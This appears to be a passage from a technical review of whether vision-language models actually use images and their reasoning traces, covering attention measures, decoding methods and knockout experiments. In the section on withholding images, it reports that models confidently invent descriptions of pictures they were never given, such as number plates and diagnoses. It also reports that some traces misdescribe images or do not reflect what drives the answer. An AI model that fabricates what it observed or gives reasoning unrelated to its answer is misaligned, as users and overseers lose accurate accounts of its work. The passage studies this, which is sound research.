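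The high rates of following also need some caution because the traces were short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the whole trace is one sentence calling it enlarged, editing that sentence changes the answer itself, and the model only has to copy it. When the text was in the thinking section, LLaVA-Med followed 86% of edits about whether something was present, and MedGemma followed 74%. For edits that swapped left and right, the rates were 17% and 47%, though from only 29 and 38 questions. It is hard to extrapolate from such short traces to the several hundred words a thinking model might write.

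### Making the answer follow the reasoning

Having found that models made little use of their rationales, Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the way models choose each word of the answer. Their method, rationale-enhanced decoding (RED), has the model make two separate predictions, one from the image and question and one from the rationale and question, and multiplies them:

p(next token) ∝ p(token | image, question) × p(token | rationale, question)^λ

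The exponent λ sets the weight of the rationale. Suppose the image alone gives "four" a probability of 0.6 and "five" 0.4, while the rationale alone gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so "five" wins with a normalised probability of 0.73. With λ = 0.3, the two are almost tied. The researchers prove that this product is the best compromise between making the answer likely given the rationale and keeping it close to the prediction from the image. They choose λ for each task on held-out data. The method needs no training.

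They then compared RED with ordinary decoding on GQA, using scene graphs from three sources. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary decoding, then with RED.

| Model (accuracy with no rationale) | Its own scene graph | GPT-4's scene graph | Another picture's scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (40.0%) | 44.5 → 45.9 | 45.8 → 48.9 | 44.4 → 39.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B (45.3%) | 44.5 → 47.5 | 45.6 → 50.0 | 44.3 → 43.3 |
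| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (60.9%) | 46.7 → 61.9 | 50.9 → 63.1 | 51.8 → 41.7 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B (65.2%) | 60.4 → 65.9 | 57.8 → 67.9 | 60.9 → 58.7 |

RED forces the answer to depend on the rationale, so the drop in accuracy with another picture's scene graph confirms that the method works but is little evidence of how models normally behave. The gains with the models' own scene graphs are more informative, because they suggest that the graphs held useful information that ordinary decoding failed to use. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though, adding a scene graph had lowered accuracy by 14 points, so RED's 15-point gain left it just one point above where it started.

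The Qwen row is also evidence against the claim that models ignore their rationales. Under ordinary decoding, Qwen scored five points higher with another picture's scene graph than with its own, so its own graph was evidently making its answers worse.

Some of the lost accuracy may be due to wording. When asked where a fire hydrant was, Gemma-3-12B answered "foreground" when answering directly, "lower-left corner" with its rationale and "grass" with RED. Only "grass" counted as correct, but all three locations appeared in the rationale.

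### Checking the trace against the picture

Uppaal and colleagues, whose split between perception and reasoning steps an earlier section introduced, measure the other dimension of the four-case table. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, describes the image for itself before it labels the trace sentence by sentence. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of sentences about the picture that are false:

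unfaithful perception rate = false perception sentences ÷ all perception sentences

If a six-sentence trace has four perception sentences and one of them is false, its rate is 25%. For a whole dataset, the researchers pool the perception sentences from all the traces and calculate the share that are false. The rates below are for four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on MMVP, a benchmark of 300 perception questions.

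| Model | Unfaithful perception rate | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The model with the highest rate of false sentences gave the most correct answers, and the model with the lowest rate gave the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that more truthful reasoning doesn't always come with more correct answers. Moll, Graf and colleagues found a similar separation between accuracy and explanation quality in six VLMs on medical images (*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*). The rate of false sentences also varies with the test. For ThinkLite-VL, it was 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, a benchmark built around visual illusions and misleading questions.

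The check against human judgment is weaker than the correlations suggest. Two annotators, who both co-wrote the paper, counted the perception sentences and the false ones in each trace, and the paper correlates their counts with the judge's. A judge could therefore flag the wrong sentences and still agree perfectly if it flagged the right number. Agreement on false sentences also varied by subject, from 0.82 on college-level questions to 0.56 on school science. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did almost as well overall as Claude 4 Sonnet (0.66 against 0.69), so the method does not depend on one company's model.

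This rate measures whether a trace describes the image accurately, not whether the model used the trace to reach its answer. A model could score 0%, the best possible result, even if its descriptions had no effect on its answers.

The same paper also tests whether correcting false descriptions of the image changes the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the first false perception sentence in a trace, the reasoning model rewrote it in up to three attempts, and the trace continued from there. On HallusionBench, ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful perception rate fell from 22.0% to 7.9% and its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%, which suggests that its answers depend at least partly on its traces. But each correction also signalled that a stronger model disagreed with the description, so some of the gain may have come from that outside help. Accuracy also did not always rise. For OpenVLThinker on MMVP,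 the unfaithful perception rate fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but accuracy dropped by three points.

### Does a clean trace guarantee a clean answer?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tested whether hallucinations (statements the image does not support) pass from the trace to the answer. They had two reasoning models, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision, describe photographs, and checked the objects mentioned in the trace and in the final description against human annotations. When the trace mentioned no absent objects, the final description almost never did either. When the trace contained a hallucination, most final descriptions did too, though a noticeable minority did not. The share with hallucinations was higher than for descriptions by the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL.

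The paper calls this a causal analysis, but the researchers sorted traces by quality and did not alter them. A model is likely to make few mistakes in either the trace or the description when the photograph shows a single dog on a lawn, and more in both when it shows a cluttered kitchen, even if neither text influences the other. The task also makes a close match more likely, since both texts describe the same picture and the description can largely repeat the trace.

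"Clean" also has a narrow meaning here, because the measure counts only mentions of objects that aren't in the image. A trace could get every colour and position wrong and still count as clean. If a question needs more than description, a trace that describes the image accurately can still lead to a wrong answer. Uppaal and colleagues show a case in which ThinkLite-VL describes the picture correctly and then reasons to the wrong option.

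Training can make a model's rationales more accurate while making its decisions depend less on the visual evidence behind them. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained four small VLMs on written rationales. The average score for how well their rationales matched the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, but a score for how their decisions responded to changes in the visual evidence behind the rationale fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

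### Swapping the image

Another test of the link is to change the picture from the start, without editing the trace. If a model supports its answer with visual details but gives the same answer for a different picture, those details may have played no part in the answer. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* makes this argument with an example. The researchers took a question about whether the liver in an abdominal CT scan was normal and replaced the scan with a chest X-ray. One model wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then described the liver as normal in size and shape.

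The underlying paper is Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions, one on text alone and one on images with text. Each model answered 400 questions from four medical benchmarks with the right image, a blank grey one, and a random one from the same benchmark. Three of their measures matter most here:

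- Visual reliance score: accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the random one.
- Image sensitivity: the share of answers that differ between the right image and the random one.
- Hallucinated visual reasoning rate: the share of all responses in which the trace makes a new visual claim but the answer is the same for both images.

| Model | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity | Traces with visual claims | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
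|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.5% | 0.127 | 48.2% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 0.105 | 50.0% | 74% | 40% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 0.100 | 39.8% | 70% | 43% |

The last column is a share of all responses, although the Cohere post describes it as a share of visual claims. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 61% of the responses that contained a visual claim.

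Two different scans will often call for the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so Zafar and colleagues are wrong to infer from the 39.8% sensitivity that the other 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers "ignore image content entirely". If a model based every answer on the image and said yes 70% of the time, its answers to two unrelated images would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), giving a sensitivity of 42%. The fall from 48.2% to 39.8% after training is informative, but the model may have become more one-sided in its answers without relying on the image any less.

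On VQA-RAD, sensitivity fell from 43% to 29% after training on images, while visual reliance rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The researchers attribute this to better text shortcuts. If every question had two possible answers, however, swapping the image would have turned right answers wrong in 26% of cases before training and 23% after, and wrong answers right in 17% before and 6% after. In that case, training would mostly have removed erratic changes and left the useful influence of the image nearly intact.

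The word "hallucinated" also overstates what the rate measures, because the rate does not depend on whether the model's visual claims are true. The researchers detect these claims by looking for phrases such as "shows" or "left" that add something to the question. A model that correctly describes two healthy livers and says "normal" both times counts as hallucinating both times. In the paper's most striking result, the text-trained model did better on pathology slides with the wrong image (65%) than with the right one (56%), but this comes from 100 questions, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

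Removing a single object is a more precise intervention than replacing the whole picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tested eight open VLMs this way, with their native thinking modes switched off where possible. It measured how far the answer probabilities shifted and whether the explanation mentioned the removed object. Traces written before the answer sometimes left out an object whose removal shifted the answer probabilities a lot. Explanations written after the answer tracked these shifts better, although they cannot have caused the answer. So even if a trace names the right evidence, that does not show that the trace produced the answer.

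### Withholding the image from closed models

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading closed models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching any image. The models included members of the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across 200 questions in 20 categories, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding prompt instructions common in evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models invented details such as number plates and expiry dates. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, it reported disease more often than normal findings.

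Four of the models also answered six standard benchmarks without the images or videos, and kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of this is guessing, because the ratio does not subtract chance. A model that scores 75% on yes-or-no questions with images would keep two thirds of that by guessing at random. The share kept also varies widely. In a later experiment in the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images, compared with 69% with them.

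The study establishes that a detailed, confident visual description is no evidence that a model has looked at anything. This does not mean that models ignore the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they make no such claim.

An invented description, like that of the imaginary kite, might still influence the answer. The researchers came close to testing this when they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, the model did better in 23 subjects and worse in five when it was left to assume there was an image. Writing out an imaginary picture may have helped the model draw on what it knew about such questions. But the instruction to guess may also have made it more cautious. Since the prompt and the reasoning trace changed together, the comparison cannot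 show which of them lowered the accuracy.

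## How much attention goes to the image during reasoning?

A model can describe a picture it never received, so its text doesn't reliably show whether it is using the image. In open-weight models, researchers can instead record how much attention each token of the trace gives to the image tokens. Several groups have done this to find out whether reasoning training makes a model look at the image less. They reached opposite conclusions, partly because "attention to the image" can mean several things.

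### Amount, concentration and location

Visual attention is the share of a token's attention weight that falls on the image. To get a single figure, researchers add up the weights on the image tokens in each head and then average over heads and layers:

visual attention(t) = (1 / LH) Σₗ Σₕ Σⱼ aₗₕ(t, j)

Here aₗₕ(t, j) is the weight that generated token t places on image token j in head h of layer l, H is the number of heads per layer and L is the number of layers. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses this formula, and *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes much the same calculation.

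Different patterns of attention can produce the same average across heads. A model with ten heads averages 0.10 if every head gives a tenth of its weight to the image, or if one head gives all of its weight and the other nine give none. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) plots the highest image attention in any head next to the average, which helps to tell these cases apart.

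Visual attention also doesn't show where in the image the weight falls. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, add a measure of concentration and a measure of location. For concentration, they rescale the weights on the image tokens so that these add up to one, call each rescaled weight pⱼ, and compute the entropy:

entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

If the photograph of the toy shelf has 1,200 image tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly over all of them, the entropy is 7.1. If the head spreads it evenly over only 60 of them, the entropy is 4.1. For location, they compare the part of the image that matters for the question with the image as a whole:

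relevant-region ratio = average weight per token in the relevant region ÷ average weight per image token

Suppose the four red objects cover 60 of the 1,200 image tokens, or 5%, and receive 20% of the attention that goes to the image. The ratio is then 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.

A head can score high on one of the three quantities and low on another. A head that puts a third of its weight on the orange ball and none on the rest of the picture gives the image a lot of concentrated attention, but its relevant-region ratio is zero. A head that gives the image only 1% of its weight, all of it on the red objects, has the highest possible ratio, 20.

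### Why a longer trace lowers the share

The share of attention on the image also depends on how much text the model has written. Suppose the input has 1,000 image tokens and 200 text tokens, and a head gives every token equal weight. The image tokens get 1,000 ÷ 1,200 = 83% of the attention. After the model has written a trace of 3,000 tokens, they get 1,000 ÷ 4,200 = 24%, even though the head still weights every token equally. To keep the image at 83%, the head would have to give each image token 16 times the weight of a text token.

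This dilution has real effects, because an attention head outputs a weighted average and the image now makes up a much smaller part of it. But a falling curve alone doesn't show that the model favors image tokens less than before. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), image attention peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens, then falls as attention to earlier text grows. Dilution could explain much of the fall but not the initial peak, since a few tens of tokens barely change the total.

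One correction is to divide the average weight on an image token by the average weight across all input tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *Seeing but Not Believing*. In the example above, this relative attention is 1.0 both before and after the trace. But it can mislead in the other direction, by rising when the image's share of attention hasn't changed. If the image kept a constant 20% of the attention while the input grew from 1,200 to 4,200 tokens, its relative attention would rise from 0.24 to 0.84. Another option is to compare models over the same stretch of text, as *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* does in some comparisons by cutting every output to its first 250 tokens.

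### Does reasoning training reduce attention to the image?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, made an early case that reasoning reduces attention to the image. They reported that a reasoning model attended less to the image and more to the instruction than its non-reasoning counterpart, and that its attention to the image dropped further in the deeper layers. When they steered the model into writing longer traces, attention to the image fell again and attention to the instruction grew. Spreading attention over more tokens would not alone produce this pattern, because it should reduce the instruction's share as well.

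Fang and colleagues also found that, on 300 everyday photographs, reasoning models gave substantially less attention to image tokens than Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that this contributes to hallucinations. In the main text, they present the difference as a chart and don't explain which generated tokens the average covers, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference comes from longer outputs.

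A Princeton senior thesis, *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), found the opposite. On rendered scenes of simple shapes and questions about driving, the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at 8 and 30 billion parameters gave more attention to the image than the instruct versions, but focused it less precisely on the relevant objects. Comparing matched versions of the same model is an advantage, but this is a student thesis and its abstract gives only the direction of these differences, not their size, so it can't settle the matter.

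The thesis also reports that the thinking models' visual attention was heavily concentrated in the reasoning phase, so a study that measured attention only from the final answer could reach a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) measured attention from the answer tokens and found that less than 4% went to the image and far more went to the reasoning trace.

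Three other studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined the supervised training that often comes before reinforcement learning. It found that R1-OneVision, one of the reasoning models in Fang and colleagues' study, had almost the same attention pattern as its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. OVR-CS, whose supervised training used only text, gave clearly more attention to the image. The study's score is the attention that the question's tokens give to the image, divided by the attention they give to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input. The score therefore describes how the model reads the question and doesn't depend on the length of the trace.

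*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied three model families and found that trace tokens gave more attention to the image after reinforcement learning than after the preceding supervised stage. The measure averages attention over trace tokens and divides by the number of image tokens. That number stays the same as the trace grows, so dividing by it doesn't correct for dilution. However, the increase appeared only in the middle and late layers, which a difference in trace length would not obviously explain.

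The increase can also be very small. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in simulated environments, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Relative attention to the image rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while relative attention to the text fell from 2.70 to 2.66. After training, a text token still received more than seven times as much attention as an image token.

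| Study | Comparison | Material | Measure | Attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Reasoning models and Qwen2.5-VL | 300 photographs | Averaging not explained in the main text | Lower in reasoning models |
| *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* | Thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-VL | Simple shapes, driving questions | Amount and location | Higher in thinking models, less precise |
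| Luo and colleagues | Reasoning models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 200 visual mathematics problems | From question tokens, relative to system prompt | Unchanged in R1-OneVision, higher in OVR-CS |
| Li and colleagues | After reinforcement learning and before it | Visual reasoning | From trace tokens, per image token | Higher in middle and late layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | After reinforcement learning and before it | Questions about simulated environments | Relative to the average token | Slightly higher |

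These results don't support a general rule that reasoning training reduces a model's attention to the image. Attention could fall during supervised training and partly recover during reinforcement learning, which would fit both Fang and colleagues' result and Li and colleagues'. That pattern wouldn't easily explain why R1-OneVision matched its starting model, although Luo and colleagues measured attention before the trace began. We also have little reason to expect the same change in every model. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning objectives have no term for visual attention, so training can change attention only through its effect on the output.

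Luo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.96 between their score and average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the ten models came from only seven projects and differed in much more than attention. When they increased attention to the image and reduced attention to the system prompt in three models, without retraining them, accuracy rose by only 1% to 2%.

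### Does the attention fall in the right place?

Peng and colleagues tested seven models on 1,450 questions about text in photographs, with the relevant regions already marked. They asked each model to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to focus on the relevant region. Both the relevant-region ratio and accuracy were lowest with the step-by-step prompt and highest with the region prompt. The ratio was also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

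The paper's formula measures attention from the last token of the question, before the model has written any reasoning. The experiment shows that a request to reason changes how the model attends to the image before it starts reasoning, but it can't show whether attention scatters during multi-step reasoning, as the paper concludes.

In the same study, heads that gave more attention to the image also tended to spread that attention more widely, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 in five models. This resembles the thesis's finding that thinking models attend to the image more but less precisely. However, Peng and colleagues compared heads within a model, and the same relation need not hold between two versions of a model.

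Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the trace to the image in *Mind's Eye*, a benchmark of visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. When the trace mentioned something visible, such as "option A", they calculated what share of that token's attention within the image fell on the region it referred to. The average was 0.18 over 20 items spread across eight tasks, or 0.21 after a correction for diffuse attention to the background.

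The 0.18 means little without the size of the regions, though they take it as a sign that the reasoning is poorly grounded in the image. If option A fills a sixth of the image, evenly spread attention would give 0.17, so 0.18 would suggest almost no focus on it. But if option A fills only 3% of the image, 0.18 is six times what evenly spread attention would give.

A larger analysis in the same paper avoids much of this problem by comparing how much attention each answer option received. It covers 200 items and uses only the model's last layer. When the model answered correctly, the correct option received a larger share of attention than the wrong ones (0.24 against 0.16). When it answered wrongly, the option it chose received about as much as the correct one (0.18 against 0.17).

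The researchers call well-placed attention necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, but they report only a modest correlation (0.34), which can't establish that it is necessary. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The model answered 87 of the 200 items correctly (43.5%), but the paper reports only 35.7% accuracy on the quarter of items with the most attention on the correct option. With a positive correlation, accuracy on that quarter should normally be above average.

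A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families on photographs in which people had marked the evidence needed for each question. In the deeper layers, the marked regions received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers call this "seeing but not believing". They analyzed how models process the input when answering, but did not examine long reasoning traces.

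This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that correct answers come with better-aimed attention. The relevant region can receive more attention than the rest of the image whether the answer is right or wrong, and still more when it is right. The thesis is harder to reconcile with their finding, because it found that the amount of attention separated correct answers from incorrect ones but its precision did not. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure in written reasoning, where attention falls on the right region but the text gives the object the wrong attribute. In the toy shelf example, the model would attend to the red cup but write that it is blue.

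### Why attention does not establish use

An image token can receive a large attention weight but contribute little information. Suppose one image token has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.05 and the second a vector of length 0.2, so the second contributes four times as much with a fifth of the weight. Later layers may then cancel either contribution or make no use of it.

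Researchers had a similar argument about text-only models in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with other measures of importance, including how much the output changed when they removed an input word. They found no consistent correlation, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts. They also shuffled the weights and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly the same. Many very different sets of weights led to similar predictions. If a model would give the same answer while attending to other words, its attention map is a doubtful explanation of that answer.

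Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the conclusion depends on whether an explanation must be the only possible account of a prediction or just a plausible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered weights after training without showing that a trained model would ever produce the altered weights. They proposed four tests. One measures how much the weights vary between training runs, and another checks whether a model does just as well with uniform weights, in which case the learned weights can't explain much.

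In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached an intermediate view. They found that attention "noisily predicts" an input's importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. These studies concerned much simpler models than today's VLMs, where information passes through dozens of layers and can move between tokens along the way.

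That movement is a particular problem for measures based on a relevant region. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how models keep track of which coloured square is on the left. Swapping only the image tokens covering the squares with those from another picture did not reliably change the answer, but also swapping the strips of background around the squares did. A model that attended to the background could therefore be collecting the information it needed and still get a poor relevant-region ratio. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, likewise found that the image tokens with the most influence on the answer often lay outside the target region.

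A good ratio can also be misleading. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that VLMs are consistently biased towards the border of the image, so a red brick at the end of the shelf might receive extra attention regardless of the question.

Low attention to the image doesn't show that the answer is independent of it, since the model may be using visual facts from the reasoning trace when it produces the answer token.

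*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* allows a direct comparison of attention with dependence on the image. To measure dependence, the researchers kept the trace fixed, replaced the image with a blank one, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. They also divided attention to the image during the answer by attention to it during the trace, so that a lower ratio means relatively more attention during reasoning. These are the results on charts:

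| Model | Attention ratio, answer to trace | Dependence on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The two Qwen models have similar attention ratios, but blanking the image had sixteen times as much effect on the larger one. InternVL3.5-8B has the lowest ratio of the three, and it depended on the image less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. As printed, the ratio adds up attention over all the tokens in each part, so a longer trace lowers it even if attention per token stays the same.

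Changing the attention, or hiding what it falls on, gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning and added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of image tokens in its later layers. This recovered part of the accuracy gained through reinforcement learning, so greater attention to the image probably contributed to that gain. But they chose the bonus size by trying several values, and the result doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the image.

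*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) studied three VLM families that had no reasoning training. Masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models needed those patches. But how sharply attention was focused had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001 across 3,090 cases).

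*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) uses random masking as a control in a model with a dedicated component for finding relevant image regions. Masking the regions that this component attended to cut accuracy on V\*, a test of fine visual detail, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. In this model, the component attended to parts of the image that the answer depended on. But masking hides a region from the start, so the test doesn't show whether the model needed that region while reading the question or went back to it during the trace.

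## What happens when the image is taken away mid-answer?

To find out when a model needs the image, researchers show it the image at first and then remove the image partway through the answer. A drop in accuracy means the model still needed something from the image at that point. If accuracy holds, the model could finish without the image, for any of several possible reasons.

### Ways of cutting off the image

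An attention knockout leaves the image in the key-value cache but stops chosen tokens from attending to it. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, the researcher adds minus infinity to each score between a blocked token and an image token. The image tokens then get a weight of zero, and the other weights grow to add up to one. Suppose a token would have given 30% of its attention to the image, 50% to the question and 20% to the trace so far. After the knockout, it gives 71% to the question and 29% to the trace. The researcher can choose which tokens to block, in which layers, and from what point in the answer.

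Cache removal deletes the image tokens' keys and values. For tokens written afterwards, this has the same effect as a knockout in every layer. Because it also frees memory, much of the evidence comes from people trying to make models cheaper to run.

Neither method erases the information the model has already extracted from the image. The model processed the question and the first part of the trace while the image was available, and it can still use the states it stored then. A stricter method is to restart the model without the image, giving it only the question and the text of its unfinished trace, so that it has to recompute all its states from that text.

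| Method | Stored states of the image | States of earlier text, computed with the image | Words of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Kept, but blocked tokens cannot read them | Kept | Kept |
| Cache removal | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Restart without the image | Gone | Gone, recomputed from text alone | Kept |
| Image-state swap | Replaced with those of another image | Kept | Kept |

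The last row is a variant that gives the model false visual information instead of none.

### Reasoned answers need the image for longer

Osaka and colleagues ran the most detailed knockout experiments. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, is not a thinking model and reasoned only when prompted. They measured:

knockout loss = accuracy without the knockout − accuracy with the knockout

In the simplest task, the image shows six or seven coloured shapes, and the model has to say how many have a given colour. When the model answered directly, blocking the question tokens' access to the image lowered accuracy, but blocking access only for the tokens after the question did not. This fits the early-encoding route, in which the question tokens collect the image information needed for the answer.

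When the model reasoned first, it also needed the image while it was writing. Blocking access to the image from the beginning of the response lowered the score by 24 or 28 points on a set of 50 images, depending on the technical settings of the run. Blocking access after 32 tokens caused about two thirds of the loss caused by blocking it after the first token. Blocking it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss.

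The same contrast appeared on TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs, such as how many laptops are in the picture. There, the loss for reasoned answers had faded by 32 tokens. Reasoning did not improve accuracy on these questions when the image was available, and reasoned answers with the image blocked were less accurate than direct answers with it available.

The instruction to reason does not explain the difference. In a control, the researchers kept the instruction but forced the response to open with "Answer:", which left the model no room to reason, and the loss disappeared. But reasoned answers are much longer than direct ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of blocking the image over more tokens.

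These results are evidence against the view that the trace only justifies an answer the model already has. On the same pictures, the model could answer directly using what the question tokens had collected. If it had kept that answer while writing the trace, blocking the image then should have done little harm. A likely explanation is that the model needs to look at the shapes again to list them, makes mistakes in the list when it can't see them, and then counts from the faulty list. If so, a faulty trace can change the answer, but that wouldn't show that an undisturbed trace changes an answer the model would have got right without it.

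### The loss disappears once the facts are in the text

If the model looks at the image to write down facts, it should need the image less when the question already contains those facts. Osaka and colleagues tested this by adding text to the counting questions. A complete description gave the colour, shape and location of every object, but not the count. A partial description left out the colours, and an unrelated text was as long as the complete description.

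With the complete description, they saw no loss at any point where they cut access to the image. The partial and unrelated texts didn't prevent losses, so the extra text had to contain the colours the question asked about.

They found a similar effect on GQA questions about the colour of an object in a photograph, such as the rope a skier is holding. Blocking the image during the answer had little effect on accuracy if the image was available during the question. When they also blocked the question tokens, accuracy fell, and a complete description removed the loss. But that description included the colour of the rope, so this test mainly shows that the model can use an answer it has been given.

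A harder version of the counting task has two questions, as in the yellow-star example earlier. The model names the quadrant that contains a particular object, then says how many of the two other objects in that quadrant have a given colour. The researchers wrote the first reply themselves. When that reply named the quadrant and gave the colours and shapes of its objects, blocking the image during the second answer barely reduced accuracy. When it gave only the quadrant and the shapes, in the same number of tokens, blocking the image did lower accuracy.

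The loss also disappears once the model has written the colours. Responses mention colours at different points, so the researchers chose when to remove the image separately for each response. The early removal came just before the model wrote the colour of the first of the other two objects. The late removal came once the text gave both colours, or listed the objects in a way that implied the correct count. Across all the responses that reached each stage, removing the image early caused a loss of 16.7 points, and removing it late caused no loss.

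A loss after the early cut might only mean that the knockout confuses the model. To check, the researchers recoloured objects in the picture so that the correct count changed, then replaced the original image's stored states with those from the altered picture. They kept the states of all the text. When they made the swap before the model had written the colours, its answers moved towards the count in the altered picture. They saw no such movement on the same 79 images when they made the swap afterwards.

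Two controls make disruption an unlikely explanation for the early effect. Replacing the states with identical ones reproduced the original response token for token in every case checked. Recolouring an object in another quadrant, which left the correct answer unchanged, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

The late result is more informative than an ordinary knockout because the model still had access to an image that contradicted its text. Its answers still agreed with the text. The next section covers a related swap that Shi and colleagues made after a finished trace.

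The model may already have settled on its answer by the late cut. To tell whether it was counting from its written list, the researchers would have to edit the list as well.

### The same words can come with different hidden information

A model carries forward more than the text it has written. Osaka and colleagues showed this by taking the first 64 tokens of a model's response to the second question in the quadrant task and having the model continue from there. They varied whether the question tokens could read the image, while the 64 response tokens always could. They then compared letting the model continue normally with blocking the image from token 65 onwards.

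The experiment used two sets of opening words, one from responses in which the question tokens could originally attend to the image and one from responses in which they couldn't.

| Question tokens' access when the model wrote the opening | Question tokens' access when the opening was replayed | Accuracy without → with the later knockout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 87% → 81% | 6 points |
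| Allowed | Blocked | 80% → 66% | 14 points |
| Blocked | Allowed | 83% → 67% | 16 points |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% → 33% | 36 points |

The model has exactly the same words in its context in both rows of each pair, but the loss is larger when the question tokens could not read the image, by 8 points in the first pair and 20 in the second. The first difference is fairly uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1 to 15 points. Even so, the question tokens seem to pass on useful information that the opening words do not contain.

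The openings also differ in content, so the two pairs need separate comparisons. Some openings written with full access already gave the colours needed for the answer, but none written without it did. In the free responses that supplied the openings, 42 responses that had given the necessary information by token 64 were correct, and all 42 remained correct after the knockout. Among full-access responses that had given none of that information by then, correct answers fell from 27 to 23.

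The correct answers were split almost equally among zero, one and two, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33%. The drop to 33% therefore does not measure how much information the model lost. In 43 of the 67 wrong answers, the model stated that the quadrant contained only the object from the first question. Blocking the question tokens is an unusual intervention, and it may have caused the model to repeat this mistake.

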